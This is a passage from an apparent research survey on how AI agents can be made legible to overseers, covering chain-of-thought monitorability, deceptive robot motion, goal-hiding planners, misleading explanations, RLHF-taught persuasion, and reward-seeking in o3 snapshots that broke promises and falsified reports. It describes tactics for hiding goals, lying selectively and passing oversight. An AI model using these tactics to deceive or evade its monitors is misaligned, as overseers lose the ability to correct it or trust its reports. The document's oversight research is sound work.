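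Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce, so a chain of dependent steps too long for those layers has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. People can usually read this text because the model learned to write from people. Explicable planning requires an estimate of what an overseer expects, but a language model picks up those expectations from the human writing in its training data, and the developer's main task is to keep the text readable.

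Korbak and colleagues list several ways a model's written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in normal English. Rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning can remove information a monitor needs. A new architecture might reason in numbers without writing anything down. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that training directly against a monitor helped at first, but too much of it taught models to hide their intentions while still cheating. The paper concludes that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by avoiding strong training pressure on the reasoning, even where it would improve behaviour.

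Readable text can also be incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether that reasoning includes what is needed to reach the answer. It treats faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, as a separate question. A model could write a clear and complete argument for a decision it made for other reasons.

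### What monitorable reasoning costs

OpenAI's researchers built a set of tests that check directly whether a monitor can work out something about a model's behaviour. In one type, they add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a science question, and compare many responses with and without it. If the hint changes the answers, the monitor has to detect its influence. The score is

share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

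A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that, in almost every setting, monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

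The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. They call this extra computing a "monitorability tax", a term also used for the separate sacrifice of holding back on training. Like the price of explicability, it is a ratio, here the computing needed for the monitorable option divided by the least computing needed for equal ability.

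Developers can also pay to repair reasoning that training has damaged. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning says more about its output. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output and calculate

log (probability of the output given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that output over all the sampled reasoning)

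Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 given each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is the log of 0.8/0.35, or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely given any of the four, the reward would be zero. The full method adjusts for the output's length and concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily raise its score by inventing a private code.

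They first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, this reduced its average monitorability, as rated by another model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On a set of mathematics problems, it recovered only 24 percent and kept 73 percent.

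Anwar and colleagues also tried the method on a small programming model that they had trained to conceal failed solutions from a monitor. The share of concealed failures that the monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, so it still missed most of them, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share caught to just 3.9 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. The method trains the model's reasoning directly, which *CoT Monitoring* advises against. Anwar and colleagues reply that they use no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor overlooks, but they accept that no training objective can rule out manipulation.

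### What developers reported in 2026

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. OpenAI has promised to do so for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, and has released test data and code. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used these tests to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash. The two did equally well on tests of whether a monitor could identify the steps a model had taken. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the tests to a less conventional model, which fills in whole blocks of text at a time, and found it about as monitorable as its conventional counterpart. The researchers note that it still writes the blocks in order, so the result is little evidence about models that would reason without text.

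Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. OpenAI had begun to test whether models can deliberately control how they reason, since a model that can't is unlikely to disguise its thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3 percent of cases when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This figure is only partly reassuring, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on what the model had to control and on how the researchers measured monitorability.

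The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is more worrying. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6. In the card, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. They saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. They also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

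Astra's reasoning was thus still readable, but a monitor could rely on it less than before. The tests don't establish that the reasoning is faithful when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. The pattern fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a model needing to write its reasoning down and merely tending to. A model can more easily withhold reasoning it doesn't need to write down, and a more capable model needs to write less for the same task. OpenAI released Astra despite this decline in monitorability. Korbak and colleagues' proposal would allow this, because under it developers would weigh monitorability alongside other evidence of risk, with no required minimum.

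### How the cost changes with the capability gap

All these methods make an agent easier to judge, but they draw on different expectations and restrict different things.

| Method | Source of the expectations | What it constrains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable planning | A model of the observer, or people's labels | The whole plan | A cheaper plan |
| Prover-verifier training | A small verifier trained with known answers | The written solution | Accuracy (60% against 80%) |
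| Solver with translator | A small verifier trained with known answers | The account of the answer | Almost no accuracy, but it needs a second model |
| MONA | The overseer's forecasts | Each step, during training | Good plans the overseer can't foresee |
| Readable reasoning | Human writing in the training data | The account of the plan | Extra computing, and some kinds of training |

MONA is closest to explicable planning, and the performance it gives up should grow in much the same way. If the agent gets better at finding plans while the overseer's foresight stays the same, the best plan it can find improves, but the best plan whose every step the overseer would endorse may not. The overseer could hand the forecasting to a research team or a prediction market, but would then have to trust them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan test, traders might notice the hidden hints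 and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then reinforce the hints without knowing why.

How much performance a model loses through prover-verifier training should depend on whether checking stays easier than solving. If a proof is broken into small enough steps, a large gap in ability between solver and checker may matter little. But if a business strategy takes years to play out, a weaker checker may be unable to assess any version of it, however much performance the model gives up. The method failed with the smallest verifiers, which suggests that it may stop working at some point instead of gradually losing more performance, although that result comes from one kind of problem.

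When a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task, letting a monitor read it doesn't make the model less capable. As models learn to do more without writing, a developer who wants readable reasoning has to spend compute on writing that the task no longer requires, or use a smaller model that thinks for longer. No smaller model will be good enough for tasks at the limit of what models can do. The hardest tasks may still force a model to write out its reasoning, but an overseer is also least able to assess the reasoning on those tasks.

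## How the same methods can deceive

A robot can use the same estimate of what an observer will infer to compute either the path most likely to reveal its goal or the path most likely to conceal it. Less obviously, a planner that conforms to people's expectations may lead an overseer to approve a plan for reasons that are false. Training can make this worse if it teaches an agent what its overseer likes to see.

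### Motion that points to the wrong goal

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into thinking the robot is not heading for its actual goal. To produce it, they kept the formula behind legible motion and reversed the objective. A legible robot looks for a path that keeps the probability of its true goal, G*, as high as possible. A deceptive robot looks for the path with the lowest value of

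∫ P(G* | path up to time t) dt

In the hospital hall, the robot is going to the ward door on the right, and the laundry door is on the left. The table shows how probable the supervisor would think it is that the robot is going to the ward when it is two metres into the hall.

| Path to the ward | Length | Probability of the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.12 m | 0.61 |
| Legible, through (1.5, 2) | 4.56 m | 0.76 |
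| Up the middle to (0, 3), then to the door | 4.41 m | 0.50 |
| Deceptive, through (−1.5, 2) | 5.70 m | 0.24 |

The deceptive path is about 38 percent longer than the direct one, compared with 11 percent for the legible path, because the robot has to come back across the hall. Halfway through the return leg, the supervisor would still give the ward a probability of 0.41. Going up the middle adds 7 percent and gives the supervisor no information about the goal for the first three metres. In this hall, keeping a goal private takes much less extra travel than planting a false belief about it.

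Dragan and Srinivasa built their optimiser to avoid misleading people. A designer can also use the same formula to check whether an ordinary path would mislead people by accident, as some of the "functional" reaches in the tea shop did.

### How people deceive and how long it works

For the first of their seven studies, Dragan and colleagues had six people and a senior animation designer draw deceptive paths for a dot in 11 scenes. In 67 percent of cases, people feigned the other goal by exaggerating the dot's motion towards it. Some had the dot hover around the wrong object before it went to the right one. Another 14 percent of the paths alternated between the goals, 7 percent went to the wrong goal without exaggeration, and 5 percent kept the goal ambiguous. (The paper later gives the share of feints as 69 percent.)

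The formula suggests that people favoured the feint because it makes the observer confident in the wrong answer, while an ambiguous path only leaves the observer unsure. Two online studies, with 234 and 313 people, tested this by showing each person part of a path and asking where the dot was going. The deceptive paths fooled more people than the direct one, and feints fooled more people than ambiguous paths did. Near the end of the computed feint, 65 percent of people named the right goal, whereas an amateur's hovering path kept people fooled for longer.

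In a fourth study, with 120 people, a robot arm's feint fooled significantly more viewers than its direct reach did. When the arm finally swung towards its true goal, some viewers thought it was only adjusting its angle to reach the wrong goal. In the fifth study, six people reached for objects with their own arms while trying to deceive, and three used much the same feint as the robot.

The sixth study measured trust. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would take, then grab it first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and then deceived them. Afterwards, people rated it a better opponent (p < 0.001) but less trustworthy (p < 0.01). Seven thought the robot had meant to deceive them. Of the other five, two attributed the deception to a programmer and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. Trust seemed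 to fall further among people who saw the deception as deliberate, although the groups were too small to be sure.

The players who attributed the robot's behavior to a mechanical fault are more worrying for oversight, because they had just lost to a robot that misled them and had no reason to watch it more carefully next time.

In the last study, 51 people guessed the robot's goal over six rounds and learned the answer after each. The feint fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the feint was less effective than the ambiguous path (p < 0.01). With two goals, an observer who realises that the robot always points to the wrong one can choose the other.

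A third strategy, in which the robot feinted in the first round and then chose at random between feints and legible paths, did best overall. Dragan and colleagues derived it from a game in which the robot either lies or is truthful and the observer either trusts or distrusts it. If the robot lies half the time, the observer does no better than chance with either response.

In the same game, however, if the robot lies in only one round out of ten and the observer can't tell which, the observer's best policy is to trust it every time, so every lie succeeds. An agent that cared much more about some rounds than others could lie only in those and be honest in the rest. People's ability to learn from repeated deception therefore protects them well against a habitual liar but poorly against a selective one.

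### Plans that hide a goal

An agent can also hide its goal by exploiting what the observer can't see. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats hiding and showing a goal as one problem. The observer gets a clue after each action, such as a sensor reading, and tracks every situation that fits the clues so far. A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k of the candidate goals are still possible at the end, and j-legible if at most j are. The same search procedure finds both kinds of plan, but it uses a different stopping test for each and a different way of judging which steps look promising.

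In one demonstration, a robot cook had to add sugar to a cup while a person watched. The person knew the recipe might call for sugar or salt. To show its goal, the robot asked the person to pass a labelled sugar container. To hide its goal, the robot asked the person to stir something and, while they were distracted, used an unlabelled container of sugar. The robot told the person nothing false in the second plan, but it managed their attention as well as its own movements.

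Hiding a goal can require a lot of extra work. In one block-stacking example, the most efficient plan had six actions, while the plan that left an observer with three possible goals had twelve. The extra actions included picking blocks up and putting them straight back down.

When the observer already knows the goal, the agent can hide its next step instead. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner looks for a set of plans that produce the same clues but are far apart from one another, so that the observer can't tell which one the agent is following. It measures how far apart the plans are with the same three distances that the explicable planner for the self-driving car used.

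A plan can even inform one observer while it misleads another. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, give the example of a truck that has to deliver two packages out of four. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, but a hostile one can't tell the packages apart. The planner maximises

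(goals possible for the hostile observer − goals possible for the friendly observer) / (number of candidate goals − 1)

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the score is (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4. If it takes both packages from factory A, the friend knows the exact pair, the hostile observer still has all six possible pairs, and the score is (6 − 1)/5, or 1.

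An agent's overseer could be in the hostile observer's position. A plan might be perfectly clear to the customer who asked for it while the overseer learns nothing from it. But the method depends on the observers seeing different things. If both start with the same beliefs and receive the same clues, they end with the same list of possible goals and the score is zero. Giving an overseer access to everything the agent's other observers can see would therefore prevent this particular problem.

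In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022), a parameter sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. As that expectation falls towards zero, the agent's movements stop changing the observer's beliefs about its goal, and deception becomes impossible. But such an observer couldn't learn anything from legible motion either. To infer a robot's goal from its path, a supervisor needs some expectation of how the robot will move, and a robot that knows this expectation can exploit it.

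### How an expected plan can mislead

Deceptive motion is designed to produce a false belief, whereas explicable planning is designed only to produce plans that people find sensible. It can still mislead an overseer, by the following argument:

1. The overseer believes something false that affects which plan looks best.
2. The agent chooses its plan because the plan fits what the overseer believes.
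3. A plan that fits the belief gives the overseer no reason to revise it.
4. The overseer approves the plan because it looks best in light of the belief.

The person therefore approves the plan because of a false belief, which the agent's choice has helped to preserve. When the hospital robot moves the crates and takes the corridor, the supervisor approves the trip without knowing that the loop would have been more efficient.

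Sometimes the agent is mistaken and the overseer is right. People were right to worry about drinks spilling on electronic devices, and a robot that conformed to their expectations made better deliveries. A designer who doesn't know which side is mistaken can't tell whether conforming to the overseer's expectations will correct the agent's error or preserve the overseer's.

The agent's reason for choosing the plan is harder to dispute, because the planner's objective includes a reward for matching the observer's model. That objective does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

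Whether the overseer keeps a false belief depends on how much they see. In the version of explicability based on probabilities, the trip down the corridor made the supervisor more confident that the corridor was clear, so an expected plan can strengthen a false belief. But this supervisor sees only a dot on a floor plan. Someone who read the full list of actions would find the crates, and someone who timed the trip might wonder why it took so long. The argument is strongest when the overseer sees only a summary of the plan, as will often happen when the full plan is too long to read.

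An overseer might also approve the plan for reasons unrelated to the false belief, such as the robot's record of punctual deliveries. The belief then does no harm to this decision, but it could lead to a bad one later. For example, a supervisor who wrongly thinks the corridor has been clear all week may send a patient's bed down it.

When overseers may have the facts wrong and can't see a plan's details, their approval of a plan they expected is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good. This doesn't mean that every explicable plan deceives.

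### When conforming is only courtesy

People conform to one another's expectations all the time without deceiving anyone. The delivery robot that carried drinks and devices on separate trips can help show how conforming to expectations differs from deception.

Suppose an engineer fits the tray with clamps so that cups can no longer tip over, but the robot keeps making separate trips because customers still expect them. The customers have a false belief about the tray, but it makes little difference to them, and if someone explained the clamps, they would probably say the robot had been considerate. The manager has more reason to object, because the manager has decisions to make based on what the robot does. If deliveries seem slow and the manager buys a second robot, the false belief has cost money.

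Suppose the tray has no clamps and the robot makes separate trips only when someone is watching. Every trip people see is exactly what they want, so they conclude that the robot always carries drinks separately, and the manager lets it work unsupervised. The pattern of trips misrepresents how the robot behaves, even though no single trip does. The same concern applies to the robot that adapted to its overseer's trust, conforming at first and following its own best plan once the overseer relaxed.

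A reasonable test is whether the overseer would still approve after learning how the agent chose its plan and what it would do when nobody is watching. Conforming to the customers passes this test, the trips that misled the manager are a doubtful case, and the robot that changes its behaviour when unobserved fails.

Deception arguably requires an intention to mislead, which a program that minimises a distance may not have. Intention matters for deciding whom to blame, but an overseer who must approve or reject a plan is equally misinformed either way. That some players excused the deceptive arm also suggests that people are not very good at judging a robot's intentions.

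### Explanations that contain falsehoods

An agent that explains its plan instead of changing it can also deceive people. Only a restriction built into model reconciliation keeps its explanations true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) point out in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that without this restriction, an agent could give false explanations that are shorter or easier to understand.

In their example, rubble blocks several passages in a damaged building, and one rescuer wonders why a teammate is taking such a roundabout route. A true explanation has to mention every blockage. The teammate could instead say that a single door is blocked, which is false but accounts for the whole route. A lie like this could save more time as the gap between what the agent knows and what its overseer knows grows. In the hospital with forty hidden obstructions, the agent could falsely say that every other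 route is closed for cleaning instead of listing all forty.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of such behaviour. One group judged lies they might tell a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and the third judged lies they might tell a robot. Opinions mostly split into two camps. Support for white lies in explanations was highest, at about 60 percent, when the robot was being misled. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, approval persisted only if that teammate was a robot.

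In ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), Kambhampati says the survey gave "a sense of when people are willing to be told white lies". The results don't quite support that. The 60 percent were willing to lie to a machine, and no group judged a lie told to themselves. The closest was a group that judged a robot's lie to someone else. People's attitudes also vary with the kind of lie. QUT, an Australian university, describes a survey of 498 people about robots that lied about the outside world, hid an ability or pretended to have one. Respondents recognised all three as deceptive but approved of some and not others.

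Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the question with the long debate over whether doctors may deceive patients for their own good, a practice that has lost support among both doctors and patients. They cite Chester v Afshar, a 2004 British case in which a court held a surgeon responsible for failing to warn a patient of a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove they would have refused the operation. By the same reasoning, an overseer who approved a plan on false grounds has a complaint even if they would have approved it anyway, because they never had the chance to decide with accurate information.

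### True facts, selectively told

Restoring the rule that an agent may report only true facts prevents it from inventing blockages, but it can still mislead people by choosing which facts to report.

Suppose the hospital's courtyard is flooded, which raises the cost of crossing it from 12 to 30. The supervisor doesn't know about the flood and believes that the courtyard gate is locked. A robot that favours the courtyard for some reason of its own could truthfully report that there are crates in the corridor and that the gate is open.

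| Route | Cost in the supervisor's corrected model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 24 | 24 |
| Loop | 16 | 16 |
| Courtyard | 12 | 30 |

The supervisor now approves the worst of the three routes. The explanation passes the formal test for completeness because the test compares the courtyard route only with alternatives in the observer's corrected model, and none of them is better. Ordinary model reconciliation avoids this problem by assuming that the agent started with its own best plan, but the supervisor has no way to check that.

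The stricter kind of explanation, which has to stay valid whatever the agent reveals later, would rule out the trick, because the courtyard route no longer looks best once the supervisor hears about the flood. No such explanation can exist for a plan that is worse than another in the agent's own model, since revealing every difference would make the supervisor's model the same as the agent's. But someone still has to verify that the agent has considered everything it knows.

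Chakraborti and Kambhampati's survey also asked about another kind of true but misleading statement, an accurate explanation that had played no part in choosing the plan. When a human teammate gave such an explanation, only 15 percent of people objected and more than half approved. Support was even higher when a robot gave it. People apparently care more about whether an explanation is true than about whether it is the real reason. An overseer should care about both, because only the real reason indicates what the agent will do next time.

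### Training that rewards a convincing answer

A language model can come to exploit an overseer's beliefs without anyone programming it to. If its training rewards whatever an evaluator approves of, the model may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard method based on human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models are now old, and people with more time would presumably have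 caught more errors, but overseers of capable agents will often be short of time too.

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. If it writes code in the style its users prefer, it may be doing so to serve them or to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users prefer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two motives apart by changing what a model believes.

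They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

rate of the behaviour when only the grader wants it − rate when only the other party wants it

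A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because models that read about only one tended to assume that other parties agreed with it. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most tests, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

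They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
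|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about what the grader wanted than the earlier snapshot's did. An evaluator who tested both only under the belief that graders reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24 percent in the earlier snapshot to 9 percent in the late one, and would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

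The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Across 14 programming tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew during training while the balance among the other parties changed little, though the growth was unclear in some tests. The researchers also ran a short programming test on two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

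In one transcript, the late snapshot wrote in its reasoning that leadership objected to breaking any commitment and that the grader would fail an honest refusal. It then made the promise and broke it. The reasoning was easy to read, but penalising such reasoning can teach a model to hide it while the behaviour continues.

These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and they don't cover o3 after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and training on the documents may have changed the model in other ways. But those changes can't easily explain why the same procedure had a much larger effect late in the run than early on.

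### What weakens the incentive to deceive

Some evidence also suggests that training for approval need not lead to deception. The helpful provers trained to satisfy a small verifier wrote solutions in which people found errors more easily, probably because the verifier had been trained on deliberately misleading examples. The late o3 snapshot kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it expected the grader to reward honesty. Rewarding honesty can therefore produce honest behaviour, at least where the model expects a grader to check. The result seems to depend largely on whether the evaluator is easy to fool and whether it rewards the right behaviour.

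Disclosure is a simple safeguard for planners. An agent that balances efficiency against people's expectations can calculate its own best plan as well as the explicable one. A designer could have it report any difference between the two, so that the hospital robot takes the corridor but adds that it had to move crates and that the loop would have been shorter. The supervisor then gets the expected route without keeping the false belief. This works only if the designer decides what the agent reports, rather than leaving the agent to report whatever wins approval.

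A designer can use MONA during training to keep later rewards from reinforcing the steps that set up a deception. Højmark and colleagues also mention inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that they ask for something closer to what the grader rewards. They describe it as a partial remedy that can still produce unwanted behaviour in new situations.

Training a model directly not to deceive may not carry over well to new situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an early method for reducing scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to Højmark and colleagues, this kind of training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Such a model may learn only what the graders want in those particular tests.

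Adding more varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will get as much reward as one that shares the developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues suggest running their measurement during training as an early warning, because a sudden rise in the grader's influence could mean that the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. Nobody has yet shown that this works. If it did, developers could repair the grader before the model developed a strong habit of following it. But a model that had already learned to follow the grader might follow the repaired one too, and the repair would then appear to have worked whenever the model was observed.

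## When following a plan helps an overseer catch bad ones

To be effective, an overseer has to stop harmful plans and let sound ones go ahead. An evaluator needs to know how often the overseer does each, because an overseer could stop every harmful plan by rejecting everything, or let every sound one through by approving everything. Most experiments on explicable planning measured only how sensible people found plans that were sound.

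### A thousand plans, twenty of them harmful

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 plans, 20 of them harmful. If it plans without considering what the overseer expects, many sound plans look strange. The overseer rejects 30 percent of the sound plans and half of the harmful ones.

The designer then requires explicable plans. Sound plans now look normal, and the overseer rejects only 5 percent of them. The overseer might stop 80 percent of harmful plans if they can't be made to look normal, since they then stand out more than before, but only 10 percent if they can.

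| | Sound plans approved (of 980) | Harmful plans approved (of 20) | Harmful share of approved plans | Harmful share of rejected plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 686 | 10 | 1.4% | 3% |
| Explicable plans, harmful ones stand out | 931 | 4 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Explicable plans, harmful ones conform too | 931 | 18 | 1.9% | 4% |

In the bottom row, the review achieves almost nothing, because 2 percent of the approved plans would be harmful even if the overseer approved plans at random. The overseer may not notice this, because nearly every plan looks fine. When harmful plans stand out, a quarter of the rejected plans are harmful, so the overseer has good reason to investigate each one. In the other two cases, nearly all the rejected plans are harmless.

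The harmful share of approved plans depends on the ratio

share of harmful plans approved / share of sound plans approved

This ratio is 0.71 with no demand for explicable plans, 0.21 with the demand when harmful plans stand out, and 0.95 with the demand when they conform. The demand lowers the harmful share only if it lowers this ratio, so it has to make sound plans look more normal without doing nearly as much for harmful ones.

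In practice, only some harmful plans will be able to conform. With the same figures, once about 43 percent of harmful plans can conform, more than 10 of them go ahead. But because the overseer also approves more sound plans, the harmful share of approved plans stays below 1.4 percent until about 68 percent of harmful plans can conform. Between those two points, a manager who tracks only that share would see an improvement while more harmful plans went ahead.

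A plan to copy patient records to an outside server is hard to disguise as a parcel delivery. But if a plan is harmful because of a fact the overseer has wrong, it may look normal without any disguise. An agent that has learned what its overseer likes to see could also pick whichever harmful plan looks most ordinary. The better the agent is at planning, the more ordinary-looking harmful plans it can choose from.

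Few studies have measured both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues did so in a study of people correcting a robot arm, and found that legible motion had no significant effect on either.

### Judging the rules instead of the plan

A designer could ask the overseer to check the rules that every plan must obey, which are usually much shorter than the plans. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this in *STL*. They gave 62 people rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into an opponent. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must or must never happen within a certain time.

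For each set of rules, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for every right answer.

On average, participants got 45 percent right. Half of the sets of rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 percent. The scoring somewhat understates how well participants would do as overseers, because those who rejected bad rules for the wrong reason got no credit. But it is worrying that they were usually wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose, while usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

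Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the English version. People who knew more about formal methods, the field that uses such notations, scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who knew the field best were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The participants were new to the game and had nothing at stake beyond their payment, so trained inspectors might do better. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers examples of plans the rules would allow. They also suggest asking reviewers which of several sets of rules is valid, so that approval is no longer the easy answer.

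### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Such rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. A perfect overseer would approve 98 percent of the plans in the example of 1,000 plans.

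To test whether users can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated checker, a program that classifies each action as safe or risky, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the checker would have allowed. Using both would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

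Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker the default in its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), by contrast, found that the checkers in three widely used agents wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of actions that went beyond the user's request. In one example, the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete files that belonged to someone else.

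The two results are compatible. A checker can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, but whether an action exceeds a request depends on what the user meant to allow, which users often don't state.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. This suggests that people look more closely at something they can compare with what they wanted. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful. Many users may just have wanted the work done another way, and an overseer who often rejects sound plans can still miss harmful ones.

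Even an attentive user may learn little from reading a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that permission requests show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, which was not significantly different from the 67 percent of other developers who did so. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none.

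Developers who checked line-by-line records of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a record gives people something concrete to check. However, the developers were reporting their own habits, and the sample was not representative. People may also overrate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 percent of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

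### Approval that would have come anyway

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that getting someone to approve an action and helping them understand it are different uses of language, and that requirements for human oversight often fail to distinguish them. If an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, the same sentence might help the overseer understand the choice or only discourage further questions.

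Explanations can therefore raise approval without improving judgement. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the example of 1,000 plans, this effect would raise the approval rates for both good and bad plans.

Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that the overseer would have given no matter what the plan contained. Anthropic in effect tested for this by planting commands, and most testers failed.

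As a remedy, Lumbroso proposes recording every important decision with the condition that would have reversed it. The hospital robot might record that it took the loop because clearing the crates would add 14 moves to the corridor route, and that it would have taken the corridor if clearing them had added fewer than six. A second person, who sees only this record, predicts what the robot would do if clearing the crates added two moves. The designer then runs the planner with that change. If the robot still takes the loop, the record is incomplete or the stated reason was false.

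The designer should also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the parcels. If the robot changes its route, something unstated is affecting its decisions. A language model may also vary between runs, so Lumbroso recommends repeating the comparison.

This is a stronger test than asking overseers whether they understood, since people in the tea shop study misremembered what they had expected. But it tests only whether the record predicts the agent's behaviour. A robot that always prefers a dangerous short cut would pass if its record described that preference accurately. The overseer still has to judge whether the reason is good. Lumbroso also supports the proposal only with examples from personal projects, not a controlled comparison.

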